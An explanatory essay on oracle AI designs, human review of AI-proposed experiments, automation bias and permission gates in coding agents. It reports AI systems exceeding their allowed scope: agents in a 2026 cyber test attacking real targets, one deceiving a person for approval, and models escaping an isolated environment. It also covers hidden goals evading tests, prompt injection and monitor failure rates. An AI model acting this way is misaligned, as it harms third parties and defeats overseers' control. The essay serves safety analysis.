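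The example of the prosecutor shows a limit of the argument about R. He doubled the conviction rate with a single choice of investigation, so he didn't need to coordinate several answers. The argument is more relevant to an oracle that would have to mislead people consistently for twenty rounds.

The safety case also assumes that nobody has selected the training data to produce a harmful system. It doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, interactions between several predictors or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. When several forecasts would each be self-fulfilling, Bengio and colleagues would have separate software choose between them, using rules that people can inspect. Someone still has to decide whether to tell the technicians that the measurement will succeed, but people can at least see how that decision is made.

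### Whether an oracle and its human relay form an agent

In the 2025 research cycle, people return results to the system, although Bengio and colleagues warn that feeding results back would create an agent. If people always follow the system's recommendations, the loop works like an agent's, but more slowly.

Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous agency comes from combining intelligence, the ability to affect the world and the pursuit of goals. People who do whatever the AI recommends supply the ability to affect the world, so the safety of the loop depends largely on whether it pursues a goal, and which one.

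Maximising expected information gain doesn't favour any particular theory, because beliefs after an experiment must on average equal the beliefs before it. But a system that planned to gain information over many rounds would have an incentive to seek better instruments and more obedient staff. Scoring only the next experiment, assuming someone will run it, removes most of that incentive.

Researchers could test whether the system has other goals by telling it that people will do the opposite of what it recommends. An agent with the goal of keeping the brewery's tank warm would then recommend cooling it. The ranking would not change if the system were an oracle that only reported how informative each experiment would be if someone ran it. A capable agent might recognise the test and hide its goal, so passing would be only weak evidence of safety.

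The 2026 safety case resolves part of the tension. Observations made after people start using the system can enter its training data only in a later training run, so the current version gains nothing by influencing them. But the experiments it recommends still help determine the next version's training data. If one version had a hidden goal, it could select data that passed the goal on, which would break the assumption about that data. If each version has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous given that all earlier versions were safe, the chance that at least one of twenty versions is dangerous is at most twenty in a million.

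LawZero could avoid this problem by never giving the system the results of the experiments it recommends, but the system would then learn only from data that people had collected without its advice. Critics of the plan doubt that any system can reliably tell causes from correlations without intervening in the world, but an oracle can recommend interventions for people to carry out.

Other critics say the predictor would be easy to turn into an agent, as Tallinn said of Karnofsky's tool. Rob Wiblin raised this with Bengio in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in April 2026. Bengio agreed that people could repeatedly ask the predictor which action was most likely to achieve a goal and then carry out that action. He now wants to build such an agent himself, with the same safety guarantees as the predictor.

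Bengio's main concern here is that a system searching for effective actions may find ones that its safety check wrongly approves. If the check missed one dangerous action in 10,000 and the search covered a million dangerous actions, about 100 would get through. He proposes that the predictor also estimate how reliable each of its answers is, so that it can reject questions it can't answer reliably. A person choosing from a list of ten experiments is much less likely to encounter such a mistake, unless the AI searched through a million candidates to make the list.

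## Whether running an experiment amounts to reviewing it

Someone who picks one experiment from a list of ten may not know what it will do. Suppose a brewery's oracle recommends warming tank 3 overnight. The manager signs the request and an apprentice turns the dial. Neither knows that tank 3 shares a cooling loop with tank 4, and both batches spoil. The manager approved the experiment and the apprentice ran it, but nobody reviewed it. Reviewing it would have meant learning enough about its likely effects to decide whether it should go ahead.

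People who run an oracle's experiments can review them only if they:

- understand what the experiment is for
- see the whole plan, including earlier steps
- know enough to foresee the effects
- have time to think
- have some evidence besides the AI's own explanation
- can refuse without serious cost to themselves

### Seeing one step or the whole plan

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it helps to see the whole plan. Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions about actions that an AI agent proposed, half of them unsafe. In one example, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks permission to send it. The request looks harmless by itself because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary.

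Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the volunteer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the next action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the next action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

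The volunteers who saw the restrictions and the log approved far fewer unsafe requests than those who saw only a short description. Spelling out the combined effect may have helped further, but that difference could be due to chance. The study was exploratory, with only 20 people per display. Half the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had much more reason for suspicion than a technician usually has. Even with the best display, they approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

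A reviewer can't easily understand an experiment's purpose independently of the AI's explanation, because that explanation is often the only account of the purpose. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check on the company's coding agent that reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something. When the developers added the agent's messages and the results of its commands, the check did worse on a test of actions that exceeded the user's instructions. A person reviewing an oracle's proposal could similarly read the protocol and predict what it would do before reading the explanation.

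### The scientist, the technician and the contract laboratory

The table shows how well three kinds of executor would typically meet these conditions, though laboratories vary.

| Condition | Scientist who owns the question | Technician following a protocol | Contract laboratory that sees one part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understands the purpose | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Sees the whole plan | Usually | Only the protocol | No |
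| Can foresee the effects | Within their own field | For hazards at the bench | For its own part |
| Has time | If they make it | Little beyond the work itself | Only what the customer pays for |
| Has evidence besides the AI's explanation | Their own knowledge and data | What they can see | Its own test results |
| Can refuse | Yes, but wants the result | Depends on the employer | Yes, but may lose the customer |

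The scientist comes closest to being a reviewer. Le Cong of Stanford University, interviewed by the biotechnology magazine GEN, would leave much of the execution to AI but have scientists set the objectives and constraints, interpret the results and take charge of the risks. But a scientist eager for an answer may be too quick to accept a risky way of getting it.

A technician may be better than the scientist at spotting that a solvent is too close to a heater. But a protocol lists quantities and times, usually without reasons, so the technician, like the apprentice at the brewery, may not be able to tell whether a strange step is a mistake.

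The contract laboratory, like the volunteers who saw only the next action, may have no way to judge the project, even if it does its own part expertly. The customer therefore has to review the whole plan or give the laboratory enough of it to judge the project. If a scientist, a technician and a contract laboratory all handle the same project, each may also assume that another has reviewed it.

### Experts checking advice with planted errors

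Even experts with time to think may accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of this in Pakistan in 2025. Forty-four physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using AI critically, diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

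Graders who didn't know each physician's group gave the reasoning an average score of 84.9% in the group with error-free advice and 73.3% in the group with planted errors. The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the second group must have been right only about 62% of the time on the three with errors. But the trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap may reflect how much correct advice helped the first group.

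A second trial tested a remedy. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which was wrong. Some also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each recommendation, a rating and a traffic light based on the judgment of three models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Laboratories could give technicians a similar signal, although the models may overlook the same problems in an experiment that nobody has tried.

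Automation bias also affects people outside medicine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people made decisions about defendants awaiting trial, some with the help of an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities.

### High approval rates and careless approval

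Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's requests to run commands and take other actions. An earlier Anthropic figure was 93%. The company suggests that many users approve by reflex.

Reviewers who approve nearly every request may not be checking them, but the approval rate alone can't show this. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9%. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reviews requests from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The model approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests but denied 90.3% of artificial ones in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted.

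Measuring carelessness requires planting harmful requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The company's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, and adding the testers' refusals would have stopped only six more.

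These are poor results for human approval, but the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also published the study in a post explaining why it was replacing human approval with the automated check.

People did better in an independent experiment. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds who supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on every action let through about 40% of those seven. But overreach was common in this experiment, and an unrequested purchase is easier to recognise than a dangerous command.

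Uninformative approval requests are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched off the requests. In 31, they had approved a command without a clear indication of what it would do to their files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adds that people who keep approving requests may be tired or under pressure to deliver, so developers shouldn't take repeated approval as a sign of trust.

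Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of requests for individual actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users scrutinise plans more. However, users also reject plans because they would prefer a different approach, so the figure doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous plan.

None of these studies involved laboratory work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on human oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. A technician who must spend a day on an assay has more reason to question it than someone who only clicks a button. Relaying a web search takes a person a few minutes, which is much closer to clicking a button than to running an assay.

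### The cost of catching rare harms

Suppose that 1 proposal in 1,000 is harmful and that a one-minute review catches half of the harmful ones. People then have to review 2,000 proposals for each catch, which takes about 33 hours. In general, if a review takes m minutes, a share p of proposals is harmful and reviewers catch a share d of those, then

time per catch = m/(p × d).

At $60 an hour, catching each harmful proposal costs $2,000. That is too much if the typical harm is a spoiled $1,000 batch of beer, but very little if it is a death. Reviewers also reject good proposals. If they were as wary as the volunteers who had the best display in the study by Hossain and colleagues, they would turn down about 190 harmless proposals for every harmful one they stopped.

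Catching half may be optimistic when harm is this rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelling images missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. When 10% of the images were targets, individuals missed more than half of the targets. At that miss rate, a majority vote makes the problem worse. If three reviewers each miss 55% of harmful proposals independently, the majority will miss about 57%. If any one of them can stop a proposal, they will miss 17%, though they will also stop more harmless proposals.

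Screening actions by risk reduces the amount of review. In an illustrative example from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside a restricted area of the computer where the agent can do little damage, and only the other 720 need review. A laboratory could similarly allow routine measurements without review and review anything involving a new organism, a hazardous chemical or a change to the equipment.

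Suppose ten of 10,000 proposals are harmful, and a screen flags 720 proposals, including nine of the harmful ones. Suppose also that a ten-minute review catches 80% of the harmful proposals it examines.

| Method | Human time | Harmful proposals caught | Time per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute on every proposal | 167 hours | 5 | 33 hours |
| One minute on each flagged proposal | 12 hours | 4.5 | 2.7 hours |
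| Ten minutes on each flagged proposal | 120 hours | 7.2 | 17 hours |

The third method catches more harmful proposals than reviewing everything briefly, and takes less time. Flagged proposals are also more than twelve times as likely to be harmful as the average proposal, which should make reviewers more alert. But if the screen flagged only five of the ten harmful proposals, ten-minute reviews would catch four.

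People can guard against a poor screen by also reviewing cases that it passes. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for the main US food-assistance programme. When people reviewed only the cases that an AI had flagged, 17 to 21 jurisdictions reached the target for payment errors, depending on how many errors the AI detected. When people also reviewed some of the other cases, 25 to 27 did. But payment errors are fairly common, whereas in the example with 10,000 proposals, only one harmful proposal gets past the screen. Reviewing the unflagged proposals for one minute each would take about 309 hours per harmful proposal caught. Testing the screen and the reviewers with harmful proposals planted on paper would reveal a weakness much sooner.

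Reducing the number of requests doesn't guarantee that people pay more attention to the rest. Yan had a second group set rules in advance for categories such as spending money, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They received about 11 requests each instead of 18, but about 60% of the overreaching actions went through, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything. People had approved 133 of the 148 actions that went through themselves, mostly because they had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules.

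### What a relay adds without careful review

A human relay can prevent some harm even when nobody reads the proposals carefully, partly because people run experiments more slowly than an agent does. If 1 proposal in 1,000 is harmful, a technician who can run ten a day and never refuses any will run a harmful one about every 100 working days, while an agent that runs 1,000 a day will run a harmful one about every day. The delay also gives other people time to object. A colleague who knows about the shared cooling loop might notice a request that waits overnight.

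People may also notice errors by chance. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone won't reliably reveal an agent's errors, so people need to supervise the agent while it works. A technician running an experiment is already there and may smell burning or see that a tank is too full.

Refusing an oracle is also more effective than refusing an agent, because an oracle with no other way of acting can only ask again. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several of an agent's requests, but the agent kept trying other approaches, and the person couldn't tell whether it still respected the boundary.

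A relay also leaves a record of who ran what, and on whose recommendation, which helps people find the source of a mistake. Responsibility is harder to establish. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a condition called tracing, which requires that someone understood the system's behaviour and was able to influence it. A technician who signed a protocol without understanding it would not meet this condition.

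Cong thinks the risk is relatively low that an AI will escape its constraints and cause physical harm, because making a physical product still involves people, inspections and quality controls. But he told GEN that developers are making progress in connecting AI to laboratories and that users may trust AI too much.

### Trust and loss of skill

Gwern expects these benefits to shrink. He argues that people will check a tool's answers less as they use and trust it more, and that they also lose the skill to check them, like drivers who follow GPS directions. He sees signs that operational pressure in the US drone programme is leading human controllers to approve decisions without checking them.

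The testers' catch rate fell over a session, which fits the first part of this argument, but habits may develop differently over months. Anthropic's study of its own users, available in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down this increase. Still, some users seem to switch from approving each step to watching for trouble, and a person relaying an oracle's experiments could do the same.

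The evidence on loss of skill is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study that measured it directly. Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland whose clinics had introduced AI that points out possible growths in the bowel. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4%. Differences in patients or season may explain some of the drop, since nobody randomised the use of AI.

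A later prospective trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, covered 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 endoscopists and found no significant change in their unassisted detection of polyps, so the apparent loss in Poland may not be general.

Both studies measured skill at a task that doctors kept performing. Scientists who always take an oracle's recommendations would still practise running experiments but might get much less practice at designing them, and they need design skill to recognise a bad design. A laboratory could preserve some of their design skill by having them write down the experiment they would run next before they see the oracle's recommendation.

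### Ethics, animal-research and biosafety committees

Universities and hospitals already separate reviewing risky experiments from running them. In the United States, three kinds of committee do much of the reviewing.

| Committee | Whom it protects | What it mainly considers |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional review board | People who take part in research | Whether the risks are reasonable and participants can give informed consent |
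| Animal care and use committee | Research animals | Whether the study could avoid animals, use fewer or cause less pain |
| Institutional biosafety committee | Staff, the public and the environment | Whether the containment, facilities and training suit the hazard |

These committees meet most of the conditions for review better than a technician can. They see the purpose and the plan together, before work begins. Federal rules for review boards require at least one member whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other tie to the institution. A member with a conflict of interest in a study can't take part in its review. Officials at the institution may block a study that the board has approved, but they can't approve one that it has rejected, even if the scientist is eager to proceed.

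The committees also treat riskier work more strictly. A single experienced member of a review board can approve certain studies that pose minimal risk, while riskier ones go to the full board. Biosafety committees require stricter containment for more dangerous organisms. Animal committees inspect facilities twice a year, so they don't rely entirely on what researchers write.

The three committees are less independent of the AI's explanation than they may appear. If an oracle drafts the protocol and the scientist submits it without fully understanding it, the committee is reading the oracle's account of its own proposal. Members can question the scientist, and the answers may show how much the scientist has understood. Each committee also considers only its own kind of risk, and most experiments, including all those at the brewery, don't need review by any of the three.

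Committees also can't meet after every result, which matters for an AI that keeps changing its plan. But a scientist can ask them to approve a range of experiments, such as any dose below a fixed limit, with rules for when to stop. The AI can then adapt within that range, and the scientist has to return to the committee before going beyond it. A self-driving laboratory can work under the same approval, so this kind of review doesn't require a person to do the pipetting. Someone still has to make sure the software keeps to the limits.

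## Letting an AI gather information freely while people approve its actions

A person who reviews everything an AI asks for uses much of that time on harmless requests, such as looking up the best temperature for a yeast. An intermediate design lets the AI search, read and compute by itself, as an agent would. The AI can only recommend actions that would change something, and these can't proceed until a person approves them.

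### One task, step by step

Suppose the brewer uses a system like this on the stalled fermentation. The times in this example are invented, but 30 seconds per search is close to what GPT-5 took in the web research tests.

| Step | Time | Free or gated |
|---|---|---|
| Read six months of tank records | 1 minute | Free |
| Run 40 web searches, one after another | 20 minutes | Free |
| Calculate which test would be most informative | 1 minute | Free |
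| Warm tank 3 overnight | 12 hours | Gated |
| Read the new sensor data | 1 minute | Free |
| Run 20 more searches | 10 minutes | Free |
| Add fresh yeast and wait | 24 hours | Gated |

An agent that needed no approval would finish in about 36.5 hours. If the brewer takes 30 minutes to consider and start each gated step, the intermediate design takes about 37.5 hours. With a recommending oracle, the brewer would also have to relay the 60 searches and two sets of records. At five minutes each, relaying them would increase the total to nearly 43 hours and the brewer's own work from one hour to more than six.

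Nearly all the saving comes from the searches, which take half an hour without a relay and five and a half hours with one. By the speed-up formula, the two gates lengthen the whole task by less than 3%, because the experiments they delay take a day and a half.

Reading freely can also improve the requests the AI sends for approval. Before asking to warm tank 3, the AI could read the brewery's plumbing diagram and warn that tank 4 is on the same cooling loop. The brewer then has two well-researched requests to consider instead of more than sixty small ones.

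The design helps little with quick experiments that change something. If a program tunes a live web server by changing one setting a minute, a five-minute approval for each change makes it six times as slow. People could instead approve a range of settings once, or let the program test settings on a copy of the server.

### When looking something up is an action

A search reveals what the searcher wants to know. If the brewery's AI searches for how to recall a particular beer, the search company could learn of a problem that the brewery hasn't announced. Web addresses can carry information too, because a site's owner sees every address that visitors request. An address of 2,000 characters can hold about 300 words, enough for a recipe.

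Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, in the Claude Code documentation, shows how hard it is to separate gathering information from acting. Claude Code's automated check allows read-only web requests by default, but it blocks the agent from posting a link to a public sharing service if the link itself contains the content, unless the user has named that service.

Some requests also change the site that receives them. Opening a link can confirm an order, cancel a subscription or use up a one-time download. Labelling tools as read-only or destructive helps only if the tools' makers do it carefully. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always needs approval to use a connected tool that is labelled destructive, even if it is also labelled read-only.

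Agents that read heavily burden the people who run the websites they use. If a thousand agents each requested a page from a small site every two seconds, the site would receive 500 requests a second. Limiting the rate of requests would prevent this without requiring people to approve each request.

The most serious problem is that a page can contain instructions written to hijack the AI that reads it, an attack known as prompt injection. Trajectory Labs tested this for Anthropic by running 72 attack scenarios ten times each on coding agents that could browse the web. In a real setting, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or a leak of private data.

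| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without permission checks | Attacks that succeeded with automated review |
|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Automated review stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked on GPT-5.6 Sol. At the success rate that remained, an agent that encountered twelve pages containing such attacks would have about an even chance of being compromised by at least one. A competitor of OpenAI paid for the test, and OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer. For the Claude models, nearly all the protection came from the models themselves, so a brewery that switched to a different model could lose it.

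A hostile page can also fool an AI that only recommends, if a person pastes the page in, but the result is only a bad recommendation. An agent with free access to the web, fooled by the same page, could send out the brewery's recipes without anyone approving it.

Using stored pages reduces several of these risks. By default, Codex searches an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. OpenAI says it does this to reduce exposure to prompt injection, but still warns users to treat the results as untrusted. Reading a stored copy also puts no load on the original site, can't change it, and reveals nothing to its owner. However, OpenAI still receives the query, and the copy may be out of date.

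Outside a computer, most observations have side effects. A taste test uses up beer, and opening a tank lets in air. A blood test hurts, an X-ray adds a little radiation, and some animal experiments end with the animal's death. If a patient's tissue sample is large enough for only five tests, each one uses tissue that a more useful test might have needed. Reading a thermometer that is already in the tank has no such effect, so a laboratory that wants its AI to gather information freely could install more sensors.

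### Where to put the gate

Reading versus writing is only one possible boundary, and each alternative also has cases that it handles badly.

| Boundary | What runs freely | A case it handles badly |
|---|---|---|
| Read or write | Lookups | A search discloses an unannounced recall |
| Reversible or irreversible | Anything people can undo | Someone turns the heater off in the morning, but the beer has already spoiled |
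| Simulated or real | Work in simulators and on copies | The AI mistakes a real system for a simulated one |
| Low or high consequence | Anything unlikely to cost much | Nobody foresaw the damage |

The boundary between reading and writing is the easiest to enforce. An administrator can give the AI an account that can't change anything, so nobody has to judge each request. But this also stops the AI from doing harmless things like saving its own notes.

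Whether an action can be undone is closer to what matters, although people have to notice a mistake in time to undo it. Anthropic's automated check considers both reversibility and ownership. It blocks the agent from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, but lets it delete jobs it created during the session.

In a simulator, an AI can run thousands of fast rounds without human approval, as AlphaGo did in its practice games. This is safe only if the simulator has no connection to anything real. The incidents of 2026 showed that people can't rely on the AI to judge whether a system is real.

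When deciding which actions need approval, people care most about the consequences. A review is worthwhile only if it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. Suppose a ten-minute review costs $10 and catches half of the harmful actions. For a batch of beer worth $1,000, the brewer should review any action with more than a 2% chance of spoiling it. If the harm would cost $1 million, the threshold is 1 in 50,000. Nobody can estimate chances that small with much confidence, and if the AI supplies the estimates, its mistakes will let actions skip review. It seems better to use a cruder boundary, such as read-only accounts, to decide what runs freely, and to use the estimated consequences to decide how long to spend on each review.

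### Permissions in coding and research products

The table lists the main settings in Claude Code and Codex, based on the Claude Code documentation and a May 2026 version of OpenAI's documentation.

| Setting | What runs without asking | What needs approval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual | Reading files | Most edits, commands and network requests |
| Claude Code, plan | Reading, and exploratory commands that pass the automated check | Edits, until the user approves a plan |
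| Claude Code, auto | Reading and editing in the working folder; most other actions, if they pass the automated check | A few kinds of action, and further actions after repeated blocks |
| Codex, read-only | Reading files | Edits, commands and network access |
| Codex, Auto | Reading, editing and running commands in the workspace | Edits elsewhere and commands that need the network |

Plan mode is closest to the intermediate design because the AI investigates, writes a plan and then waits for approval. But approving the plan usually lets the AI make many edits without asking again. Manual mode is stricter than the intermediate design because the user has to approve most web requests as well as changes.

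Codex's Auto setting partly reverses the rule that an AI may read freely but needs approval to write. The AI can rewrite any ordinary file in its workspace but needs permission to run a command that reads from the live web. The boundary is the edge of the workspace, inside which mistakes do little harm. A laboratory could copy this by setting aside a bench of spare samples on which the AI could run any experiment.

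OpenAI's own staff work under tighter rules. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a company network policy that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The company also limits web searches to stored pages.

Since August 2026, most of Anthropic's individual and team plans have defaulted to auto mode, in which software makes most of the approval decisions. If the software blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. Users can also set limits in plain language, such as telling the agent not to deploy anything until they have reviewed it. But that instruction can be lost when a long conversation is condensed, so Anthropic advises anyone who needs a guarantee to write a fixed rule instead.

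Research products put conventional software between the language model and the laboratory. *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* (Buntz, 2026) draws on interviews with several of their makers. At Sapio Sciences, a language model turns a scientist's question into a database query, and conventional software runs it. The scientist sees the exact query along with the answer, and must sign any experiment the AI helps design.

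At a company called Potato, a language model proposes ideas, while conventional software calculates volumes and simulates the equipment before any liquid moves. If a language model had a 95% chance of getting each volume right, it would get all the volumes in a 20-step protocol right only 36% of the time. This kind of software can catch a wrong volume, but not an experiment that isn't worth doing.

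Christian Baber of the Pistoia Alliance, an industry group, told Buntz that drug companies similarly require a person to read every AI-written report before it goes to a regulator. These are companies' descriptions of their own practices, and Buntz gives no test results for them.

### Results with and without gates

The developers have published little about how gates affect the quality of an AI's work. Anthropic reports that among its business customers, people who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests than others. This suggests that removing human gates saves time, but auto mode was optional, and the keenest users may have been the first to adopt it. The number of pull requests also doesn't measure the quality of the code.

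There is more evidence about safety. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Because these are shares of flagged sessions, the rate of such harm across all sessions would be the same in both settings if the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often.

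The automated check also makes mistakes. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* gives Anthropic's figures for an earlier version, which blocked 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of real cases in which the agent went too far. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later tested the check with artificial attacks. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

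People also remove approval steps that get in their way. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. A design that requires approval for too many actions can therefore end up with fewer effective checks than one that requires it only for a few important actions.

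Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. A new experiment on animals or patients seems to deserve at least as much care.

None of these results shows whether an AI that reads freely but needs approval to act does better research than one that only recommends queries and experiments. The web research tests come closest, since they show large gains from longer searches. One of them used a fixed library of documents, so some of those gains don't require open access to the internet.

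### The incidents of 2026

In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that agents had misused internet access during one of its tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network, using seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations.

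| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It had switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse, and the exercise was about breaking into a network, so these rates are weak evidence of how often an agent researching beer would misbehave.

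The incident is relevant to the intermediate design because AISI had opened the internet connection so that agents could download tools, and the same connection let them take actions that affected strangers. AISI noticed only when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the first of these actions. It then stopped the runs within about an hour.

In the most serious case, the agent needed approval from a real person outside the test and tried to get it by deception, but the person refused. Human approval worked here, although AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being vigilant. The case also shows that an agent may try to manipulate whoever approves its actions.

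A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked the website Hugging Face. Thubron's *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* contrasts this with AISI's case, in which nobody had blocked internet access.

### Failures of enforcement and test set-up

These incidents arguably show bad testing rather than a flaw in letting an AI gather information. OpenAI failed to enforce a boundary, and AISI had not set one. AISI also acknowledges that a misconfigured prompt in some runs led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the intended scope. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI's technical report lists five factors that may have contributed, including the internet access and the disabled safeguards.

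The reply is largely right about AISI's test, but a clearer prompt might not have been enough. In some runs, agents went out of bounds even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI and Anthropic published further reviews in October. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) summarises them as finding that Mythos 5 often treated real targets as simulated and often continued after being told that they were real people with no part in the test.

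Models also differ greatly in how often they launch attacks. When Anthropic replayed the most serious run from a chosen point, Mythos 5 began the same attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Newer models aren't necessarily safer. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

If the failures lay in the set-up, then the intermediate design is only as safe as its set-up. The AI's connection itself has to be read-only, because an instruction to only read is easy to ignore. AISI draws a similar lesson, that containment should hold even if the model tests its limits. It now plans to justify each grant of internet access, control connections in more detail and monitor tests as they run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that internet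 access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

For the brewery, this would mean a search tool that returns stored pages, accounts that can read the sensors but can't adjust the tanks, and a list of approved websites for anything that has to be fetched live. If five of the 60 searches led to unfamiliar sites and the brewer took five minutes to approve each, the approvals would add only 25 minutes, compared with five hours for relaying every search.

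OpenAI's case is harder to address because the models got through an existing boundary. A brewery can limit the damage from such a failure by keeping its recipes off the machine that reads the web. It can also make some approvals require a physical action. If the heater has a manual switch and no network connection, an AI that breaks out of its software still needs someone to turn the heater on.
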